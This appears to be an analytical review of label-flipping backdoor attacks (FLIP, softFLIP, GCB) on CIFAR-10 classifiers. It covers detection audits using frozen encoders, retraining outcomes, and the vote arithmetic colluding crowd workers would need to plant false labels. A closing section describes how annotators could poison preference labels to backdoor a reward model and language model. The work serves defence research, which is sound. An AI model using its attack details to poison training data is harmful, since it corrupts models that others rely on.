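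AUROC and AUPRC can disagree sharply when false labels are rare. Suppose an audit ranks 50,000 labels from most to least suspect, with 1,500 correct labels first, then all 1,500 false ones, then the other 47,000 correct ones. Each false label ranks above 47,000 of the 48,500 correct labels, so AUROC is 0.97. But a user who deletes the top 1,500 pictures removes no false labels, and AUPRC is only about 0.31.

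### The same test on different features

Dey and Islam tested how much the features matter by changing only the network that supplied them, keeping the attack, the labels and the scoring rule fixed. For dog to cat, neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 on the features of the model trained on FLIP's labels, barely better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.967 on DINOv2's features and 0.995 on the features of a third network, trained on the correct labels.

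The AUPRC figures for both audits show the same pattern:

| Source of the features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Class averages, truck to deer | Class averages, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on FLIP's labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, 22 million weights | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, 87 million weights | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
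| ResNet-32 trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam included the network in the last row as a control. It learned from the correct labels, and a defender who had those wouldn't need an audit. It has the same design, pictures and 64 features as the network in the first row, and differs only in the labels it learned. Its good results show that the last layer of a small classifier can be a good place to look for mislabelled pictures, so the false labels caused the poor results in the first row.

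The control probably overstates how useful ordinary supervised features would be, though. It was trained for 200 passes on the correct labels of the same pictures that the audit then checked, so it had largely memorised those labels. A network trained with correct labels on other pictures would be a fairer comparison with DINOv2, but the preprint doesn't test one.

Ordinary labelling mistakes cause the same problem. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators. They chose a set in which 39.4% of the labels they checked were wrong. After two passes through the data, a test based on the ten nearest neighbours flagged 45.0% of the labels. After 40 passes it flagged 9.0%, because by then the network had fitted nearly all the mistakes.

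Li and colleagues also found a signal of wrong labels that remains after training. For each picture, they compute the gradient that its label would produce and look at how it is spread over the weights, ignoring its overall size. Fitting a wrong label makes the gradient small but leaves much of its pattern intact, and that pattern usually matches the true class better than the labelled one. On the same human labels, a score based on this pattern had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.757 for the training loss. They didn't test it on a backdoor, but it could help someone who inherits a trained model.

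A frozen encoder doesn't improve every detection method. Activation clustering looks for a separate group within each class and ignores the other classes. Its AUROC within the "cat" class of the dog-to-cat attack was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, which is much worse than guessing. The poisoned model apparently groups the flipped dogs together among the cats. That would also explain why the neighbour test fails on its features, since a flipped dog's neighbours would mostly be other flipped dogs with the same false label. DINOv2 never learned from the false labels, so it wasn't trained to group these dogs, and its features split the class almost evenly along some unrelated line. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for detectors that rely on separate groups when the encoder is fixed.

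### What the retrained models did

Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious pictures according to the trimmed class averages and trained new models on the rest. The class-average score has no natural cut-off. A threshold of 0.5 on the untrimmed score would have flagged only 61 pictures in the truck attack and 3 in the dog attack. They therefore counted the pictures that scored above 0.5 for neighbour disagreement and deleted that many from the top of the class-average ranking. A user can do this without knowing which labels are false.

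In the truck-to-deer attack, this check led to the deletion of 2,981 pictures. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%, about the natural error rate. Clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.2%, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on correct labels. At least 1,481 of the deleted pictures had correct labels, but SPECTRE had to delete 10,000 pictures for a slightly worse result.

In the dog-to-cat attack, the audit deleted 2,728 pictures and the attack's success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3%. Since 6.1% of dogs are classified as cats even without an attack, about a fifth of the increase caused by the attack remained. More than 150 false labels must have survived, because catching 90% of all the false labels would have required 3,432 deletions.

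### Flips that look ordinary to their neighbours

Some dogs look so much like cats that the label "cat" doesn't stand out. Dey and Islam counted such cases for every pair of classes. For dog to cat, they counted the dogs in the training set for which at least half of the 20 nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features were cats. Relabelling one of these dogs "cat" would give it a disagreement score of 0.5 or less, and the neighbour test wouldn't flag it. There were 265 such dogs. No truck had that many deer among its neighbours.

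These are the four pairs for which they also trained models:

| Attack | Flips that would look ordinary | AUPRC of the class-average audit | Success, no defence | Success after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit finds false labels less reliably as the count rises, but the attack's success rate after retraining is almost the same for counts of 72, 82 and 265. Dey and Islam therefore consider only whether the count is zero. If it is, the audit can remove the attack; otherwise, part of the attack survives.

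Even that reading depends on a single pair. Of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 29 have a count of zero, and only one of those 29, truck to deer, has a trained model. The three similar success rates may also hide real differences, because the pairs differ in their natural error rates, which the preprint gives only for truck to deer and dog to cat.

The neighbour test can miss false labels even when the count is zero. On truck to deer, it flagged 91.3% of the false labels and missed about 130. One likely reason is that the count uses correct labels for the neighbours, whereas in the attacked dataset, flipped pictures near one another can share the same false label. Another is that FLIP changes some labels in this attack to classes other than "deer". A truck relabelled "automobile", for example, is much more likely to look ordinary, and the count for that pair is 83.

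The count also requires the correct labels, so a user can't compute it for a suspect dataset to decide whether the audit will be enough. Researchers can use it to predict which pairs of classes will be hard to defend.

### A better detection score and a worse model

Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors. It estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class, and the original paper, *Confident Learning* (2019), reports finding errors in ImageNet and other well-known datasets. The method needs a prediction for each picture from a model that didn't train on that picture. To get these, the user splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, predicts the labels of the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. A picture is suspicious if the model gives its label a low probability.

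Dey and Islam ran Confident Learning on the same DINOv2 features as their own audits and deleted the same number of pictures each time. In the table, the neighbour test "with similarities" weights neighbours by similarity instead of only counting them.

| Audit | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, dog to cat | Success left, dog to cat | AUPRC, truck to deer | Success left, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
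| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 0.614 | 8.6% |
| Neighbours with similarities | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% | 0.630 | 11.4% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% | 0.968 | 0.4% |
| Class averages, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.976 | 0.2% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 0.584 | 51.3% |

On dog to cat, Confident Learning has a higher AUROC than either class-average audit, but after deletion the attack still succeeds 67.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the trimmed audit. (The 24.3% given earlier for the trimmed audit is an average over three models.) AUROC scores the whole ranking, which is mostly correct labels that no user would delete. Deletion removes only the top of the ranking, where Confident Learning puts far more correct labels.

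AUPRC explains this case better, but it doesn't reliably predict the attack's success rate either. On truck to deer, Confident Learning and neighbour disagreement have similar AUPRCs (0.584 and 0.614), yet the attack's success rate is 51.3% after Confident Learning and 8.6% after neighbour disagreement. The success rate evidently depends on which false labels an audit misses as well as how many.

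Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals within their own audits. The neighbour test with similarities has better detection scores than the plain one but leaves a slightly more successful attack on both pairs. Trimming the averages improves AUPRC on dog to cat but leaves an attack success rate of 25.7% instead of 23.0%. These gaps are about 3 points, and the table doesn't report the spread across runs. Repeated runs of the trimmed audit on dog to cat had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so chance could explain the smaller reversals, but not the larger one for Confident Learning.

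Confident Learning's weakness against FLIP may come from how FLIP chooses labels. The model that judges one relabelled dog has learned from many other relabelled dogs, so it may well give "cat" a high probability. Li and colleagues' experiments on ordinary label noise fit this explanation. With about 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, Confident Learning had an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC fell to 0.919 when a similar share of labels was wrong but the errors followed fixed pairs of similar classes, including cat and dog.

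*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes the same failure in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. The labelling errors were frequent and consistent, so a model trained on the labels learned to reproduce them with high confidence. The paper concludes that people had to review the documents to measure the error rate.

Studies of label errors often test only detection. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) uses the share of errors a method misses as a stand-in for how much cleaning would help. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), Confident Learning often ranked errors about as well as the paper's own method, but its built-in cut-off was so cautious that it caught only 42.3% of them on one set of chest X-rays. The cut-off can't explain Confident Learning's poor result against FLIP, because every method in that test deleted the same number of pictures.

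Dey and Islam recommend judging a defence by the retrained model instead of its detection score. Researchers can measure the attack's success rate on that model because they planted the backdoor, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was fairly informative in these experiments, since on both pairs the models retrained after the two class-average audits had the lowest attack success rates and the highest clean accuracy. But the best and worst audits differed in clean accuracy by only 0.9 points on truck to deer and 1.5 on dog to cat, and detecting such differences requires a test set with reliable labels.

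Removing false labels may not improve accuracy when they are a tiny part of the data. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspicious labels among 870,514 apps, and that removing them didn't improve the model. GCB needs an even smaller share of false labels on CIFAR-10.

### Where the audit may not work

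An attacker who knows which audit the user runs can choose label flips that the audit mostly misses. In the dog-to-cat attack, the class-average audit was the easier of the two to evade, but avoiding detection also made the attack much weaker.

All of the results against FLIP come from the same setup, a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 with the wave trigger and 1,500 flips. No independent team appears to have repeated them yet. Dey and Islam released their code and three of the four sets of labels, but not the dog-to-cat set, which several of their main findings come from. They tested only deletion, so it is unknown whether correcting the suspicious labels or giving them less weight would work better.

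A more serious limit is that the audit depends on a good encoder. DINOv2 has never seen CIFAR-10's training labels, but it learned from web images that include many similar animals and vehicles. When the labels are correct, a simple vote among nearest neighbours in its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 92.6% for the ResNet-32 that the audit is meant to protect. The encoder could therefore already do nearly the whole task. This may not be true for medical scans, satellite images and factory inspections, where users often depend more on outside labels because no good general model exists. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) notes that neighbour tests are sensitive to the choice of encoder. A downloaded encoder may also carry a backdoor, one of the threats that *Secure Transfer Learning* addresses.

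This check has not been tested against other label-only attacks. GCB defeated CleanLab, the software version of Confident Learning, when Xu and colleagues tested it. A frozen encoder might do better, because a reddish ship that GCB relabels "cat" for its colour should still have mostly ships as neighbours in the encoder's feature space.

softFLIP would probably escape both audits as they stand. They check only one class per picture, and softFLIP can leave the top class of every label correct. An audit of a teacher's labels would have to compare the smaller weights too, for example by checking whether a truck gets more "deer" than similar trucks do.

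## What an attacker inside a crowd-sourced annotation project would need

In FLIP's main experiments, the attacker sees every training image and sets its final label. A worker on a crowdsourcing platform has much less control because they see only the images in the batches they take, other workers may label the same images, and the buyer can compare the answers before training a model.

### How buyers collect and check labels

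*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) describes how crowdsourcing worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A buyer posts batches of small tasks that any worker can pick up. Marking which of 30 pictures are suitable for children might pay a few cents. Even conscientious workers make many mistakes, and some workers submit arbitrary answers to collect the fee. The crowd is large, anonymous and always changing, so a buyer can't easily build a list of trusted workers.

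The buyer can check workers by asking them questions with known answers, either in an entrance exam or mixed in with the paid work. Karger and colleagues point out that an exam costs money and doesn't guarantee effort afterwards. Hidden test questions are limited in number, and Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can learn to recognise them. In their experiment, workers who knew which questions were tests spent more time on those but didn't neglect the rest. The overall quality of the work rose, so workers may collude without meaning to sabotage anything.

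Most buyers instead pay several workers to label each picture and take the majority answer. In Karger and colleagues' scheme, each picture goes to ℓ workers and each worker gets r pictures, assigned at random. The buyer needs mℓ/r workers for m pictures. With 50,000 pictures, three votes each and batches of 100, that is 1,500 workers.

The buyer can also give some workers' votes more weight than others'. Nobody knows in advance who is reliable, but workers who often agree with the rest probably are. An algorithm starts with rough weights, uses them to guess the correct labels, raises the weight of workers who agree with those guesses, and repeats. Dawid and Skene introduced this idea in 1979 to combine the judgements of several clinicians about the same patients.

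Karger and colleagues measure the quality of a crowd on yes-or-no questions by

q = average over workers of (2p − 1)²

where p is the probability that a worker answers correctly. A worker who is always right contributes 1, and one who guesses contributes 0. To bring the error rate down to ε, the buyer needs a number of votes per picture proportional to (1/q) · log(1/ε), so halving q doubles the cost. A worker who is always wrong also contributes 1, because the algorithm can learn to count that worker's answers in reverse.

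The analysis assumes that workers make mistakes independently, that each worker is equally reliable on every picture, and that the average worker is right more often than wrong. Workers who agree on which pictures to mislabel break the first two assumptions.

This account describes the early 2010s. If a model now proposes the labels and people only correct them, the votes aren't independent even when everyone is honest. Whoever supplies that model has influence closer to that of softFLIP's attacker than to a crowd worker's.

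### Two percent of the labels and two percent of the votes

FLIP's main result required changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, on 1,000 pictures that FLIP picked from all 50,000. Workers who supply 2% of the labels couldn't make the same changes. They get about 1,000 pictures at random, including about 100 trucks, and very few of these will be pictures that FLIP would have picked.

Voting widens the gap. Suppose colluders hold a share p of the votes, always agree on the same wrong label, and face honest workers who are always right. With random assignment and three votes per picture, the colluders win a picture if they cast two or three of its votes, which happens with probability

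3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.2, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%. The table gives the share of pictures that the colluders can mislabel:

| Colluders' share of the votes | One vote per picture | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

With 2% of the votes, colluders control about 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels if each picture gets one vote, 59 if it gets three, and 4 if it gets five. Extra votes protect the buyer well against small groups, but the protection weakens as the group approaches half the crowd, and above half, extra votes help the colluders.

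Honest workers' mistakes also help colluders a little. Suppose honest workers are right 90% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other nine classes. When two of them label the same picture as one colluder, they sometimes disagree, and the buyer has to break a three-way tie. If the buyer does so at random, colluders with 20% of the votes decide the labels of about 13% of the pictures instead of 10.4%.

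The figures in the table are numbers of votes, and one person can cast many of them. Karger and colleagues note that if workers can take as many tasks as they like, a few eager ones will complete an enormous number. A cap on tasks per worker prevents this, but nothing reliably stops someone from opening a new account. The number of votes an attacker needs also grows with the dataset. At three votes per picture, a fifth of the votes on CIFAR-10 is 30,000. For ImageNet's 14 million pictures, the same share would be more than 8 million.

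Majority voting also discards information about disagreements between workers, which could help expose false labels. Of the 10.4% of pictures that the colluders win in the three-vote example, 9.6% are two-to-one wins in which an honest worker gave the right answer. A buyer who sent every disputed picture to a trusted reviewer would therefore catch 92% of the false labels, or over 99% with five votes. The reviewer's workload depends on how often honest workers disagree. If each is right 90% of the time, at least one of three makes a mistake on 27% of the pictures, and the reviewer has to look at most of these too.

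### FLIP with part of the dataset

Jha and colleagues tested how FLIP performs when the attacker has only a random part of the CIFAR-10 training set and the user trains on all of it. They describe a user who sends out only part of the dataset for labelling, which implies that all the flipped labels come from the attacker's part, though they don't say so. The table gives success rates for the wave trigger. Its last row repeats their baseline of relabelling random trucks from the whole dataset.

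| Attacker's share of the pictures | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips | Clean accuracy, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% | 89.8% |
| 40% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 68.4% | 85.5% | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| 100% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 89.9% |
| Random trucks, without FLIP | 7.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 90.0% |

Jha and colleagues say that the attack "gracefully degrades" as the attacker's share of the dataset shrinks, given enough flips. That is fair down to a share of 40%. At 20%, FLIP does no better than random relabelling with 1,000 or 1,500 flips, so those success rates are not evidence of a backdoor. The model may just have become worse at recognising trucks. A fifth of the dataset contains only about 1,000 trucks, so an attacker who has to make 1,500 flips has little choice among them.

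This test matches a project with one vote per picture, where the attacker's share of the votes equals their share of the pictures. To control 40% of the pictures, the share at which FLIP succeeded 74.1% of the time, colluders would need about 43% of the votes if each picture got three votes, or 45% if each got five. With 20% of the votes, they would control 10.4% of the pictures at three votes each or 5.8% at five, and Jha and colleagues didn't test shares that small. GCB is more worrying in this range, since it succeeded on 90.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures when Xu and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of the dataset.

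The comparison isn't exact, because in the experiment an attacker who controlled fewer labels also knew fewer pictures. With voting, colluders see many more pictures than they control the labels of. If they cast 20% of the votes and each picture gets three votes, at least one colluder sees 48.8% of the pictures, but together they decide the labels of only 10.4%. With five votes per picture, they see 67.2% and decide 5.8%. If the pictures come from a public dataset, the attacker can have all of them. An attacker who knew every picture and controlled a fifth of the labels might do better than 21.8%.

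How much better is hard to estimate. Suppose the attacker computes FLIP's 1,500 best flips from the full dataset, and the colluders vote for all of them. If the colluders cast 20% of the votes and each picture gets three votes, about 156 flips would survive. In the main experiments, FLIP's best 150 flips gave a success rate of 12.4%, and a random 156 of the best 1,500 would probably do worse. The attacker could try more flips, but each extra one ranks lower on FLIP's list. Jha and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't collect several votes per picture in any of their experiments.

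### Workers who lie rarely

Reliability weights are meant to reduce the influence of bad workers, but a colluder in a FLIP attack would look reliable. FLIP changes 1,500 of 50,000 labels, so a colluder who mislabels only those images is right 97% of the time. On Karger and colleagues' scale, this worker contributes (2 × 0.97 − 1)², or 0.88, to the quality of the crowd, compared with 0.36 for an honest worker who is right 80% of the time.

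For a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a worker who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). That gives the colluder a weight of 3.5 and the honest worker 1.4, so the colluder outvotes two honest workers who both gave the right answer. If colluders cast 20% of the votes and each picture gets three votes, they could win up to 48.8% of the pictures instead of 10.4%. If the honest workers are right 90% of the time, each has a weight of 2.2, and two of them outvote the colluder. Two honest workers who are right only 80% of the time also win if there are ten classes and honest errors are spread evenly, because they are then unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer by accident.

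*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a crowd in which some workers are experts on only one type of item. The Dawid-Skene method gives these workers most of the weight and then mislabels the other type, while a simple majority vote performs well. A colluder who labels everything except trucks honestly would cause the same kind of failure. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) finds that the weighted decision rule it studies quickly gets worse as estimates of workers' reliability become inaccurate.

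*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on weighted voting. The malicious workers choose answers that do the most damage on selected items, accounting for how those answers will affect their own weights. In one test, 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per document. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69. Fang and colleagues square the distances, so this may mean about 10 points on the scale rather than 94.

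They also propose two defences, both of which reduced the damage. The buyer can divide the workers on each item into groups, average each group's answers and take the median of the averages, or can find and remove workers with unusual influence on the result. But these experiments used numerical ratings, and a median has no direct equivalent for labels such as "truck" and "deer". The attackers also aimed to spoil the ratings themselves, and the experiments involved no trigger and no model trained on the ratings.

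*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tests attacks on categorical labels by adding simulated adversaries to six real sets of crowd labels. Majority voting and the method of Dawid and Skene lose accuracy after only a few adversaries join. The paper's own algorithms, which look for adversaries, stay accurate as many more join. However, the simulated adversaries target 90% of the items, while FLIP's colluders would target 3%. The algorithms may miss people who mislabel that rarely.

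A buyer can look for rare false labels by checking each class separately. According to Dey and Islam, 1,297 of FLIP's 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack are on trucks, about 26% of all the trucks in the training set. On 20 randomly chosen test questions, a colluder would get fewer than one wrong on average, which would be a good score for an honest worker. On 20 truck images, the same colluder would get about five wrong. Twenty test questions for each of the ten classes would therefore expose this pattern even if the buyer doesn't know which class is under attack, provided the colluders can't recognise the tests.

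### What else the attack requires

FLIP chooses labels for a whole collection of pictures at once, so the attacker needs the pictures before submitting the labels, but a crowd worker normally gets a batch and labels it immediately. The attacker could use a public dataset or wait until the colluders have pooled enough batches. If the pictures are private and posted a few at a time, though, the early batches will be finished before the attacker has many pictures to compute labels from. The computation is a minor obstacle by comparison, since it takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

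The attacker must also guess how the buyer will use the labels, because a list of ten class names reveals the task but not the training method. The attack works best if the buyer trains a convolutional network from scratch, and much less well if the buyer trains only the last layer of a large pretrained model. If the buyer deletes most of the false labels before training, the attack is much weaker but can still partly work.

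After that, perhaps months later, someone has to show the finished model a picture with the trigger. The annotator must therefore have access to the deployed system's inputs or work with someone who does. As with GCB, this is easier with uploaded files than with a camera, and Jha and colleagues tested all their triggers on digital pictures.

An anonymous worker is unlikely to meet all these conditions. A company that labels the entire dataset meets more of them, because it holds all the pictures, can take its time and decides every final label. Chen and colleagues imagined this kind of attacker for the multi-label attack. Someone who can edit the finished file of labels is in a similar position. Voting among the company's own staff doesn't stop either attacker, since both can change the result afterwards. FLIP's main result is therefore much better evidence about a dishonest supplier or a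 compromised label file than about a few dishonest workers.

A buyer can guard against a dishonest supplier by having someone else label some of the same pictures. Xu and colleagues recommend labelling by several parties, audits, and records of where data came from. Even a random sample of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, relabelled by a second supplier, would contain about 15 of FLIP's 1,500 flips. About ten or more of those would be trucks labelled "deer", which is an unusual mistake to see so often.

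### Whether the flips look like honest mistakes

Jha and colleagues expect false labels from colluding workers to go unnoticed among honest mistakes. They give no example of workers who planted a backdoor this way, so their argument depends on how the false labels compare with ordinary errors.

FLIP changes 1% to 3% of the labels, which is easy to miss if a buyer looks only at the number of errors. Li, Fan and colleagues tested their error detector on human labels for CIFAR-10, and 39.4% of the labels they checked were wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a report of 30% for a dataset of emotions. Typical error rates are presumably lower than in these two examples, but a buyer who expects even 5% of labels to be wrong wouldn't be alarmed by another 2%.

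The kind of error is much more suspicious. With 1,500 flips, at least 1,006 of the 5,000 trucks are labelled "deer". If every worker ignored the pictures and picked one of the ten classes at random, only about 500 trucks would get that label. Carelessness can't produce FLIP's pattern, and neither can honest confusion, because trucks don't look like deer.

Someone who looks at the pictures would probably notice the wrong labels. At least 16% of the pictures labelled "deer" are trucks, so a random sample of 20 would include a truck about 97% of the time. A smaller attack is harder to spot. With 500 flips, FLIP still succeeds 87% of the time. If the same proportion of those flips were trucks labelled "deer", about 6% of the "deer" pictures would be trucks, and a sample of 20 would include one about 70% of the time. Checking 20 pictures from each of ten classes takes a few minutes, but the same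 check for ImageNet's 1,000 classes means looking at 20,000 pictures.

A reviewer might excuse some of the false labels in the dog-to-cat attack, since even a model trained on correct labels mistakes some dogs for cats. But the attack puts at least 1,415 dogs among the "cat" pictures, more than a fifth of that class. Dey and Islam counted only 265 inconspicuous flips for this pair, and none for trucks and deer. Even if the attack used all 265, more than 1,100 of the flipped dogs would look out of place among the cats. The count is based on an encoder's features, so people might judge the pictures differently.

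An attacker could avoid the obvious cases by flipping only dogs that resemble cats. Dey and Islam found that a restriction of this kind weakened the attack. For truck to deer, requiring every flip to score 0.5 or less in the neighbour test reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 0.2%, because no trucks met the requirement. For dog to cat, the success rate fell gradually as they tightened the limit.

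### Preference labels for language models

The same kind of worker also supplies labels for training language models. In a common method, a worker reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A colluder could mark the worse answer as better, which, as in FLIP, changes only the label. The voting arithmetic is the same if several people judge each pair. False labels may be harder to detect, though, because honest people disagree more often about which answer is better than about whether a photograph shows a truck or a deer. Planting a backdoor may also be harder, because the flipped choices have to teach the reward model to respond to a trigger, and the language model then has to learn that response from the reward model's scores.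 If the trigger is a phrase that already occurs in some prompts, the workers could reverse their choices on those prompts, much as the multi-label attack relabels photographs that already contain its trigger. If the phrase never occurs, they would need a text equivalent of FLIP, and experiments on image classifiers can't show whether one would work.
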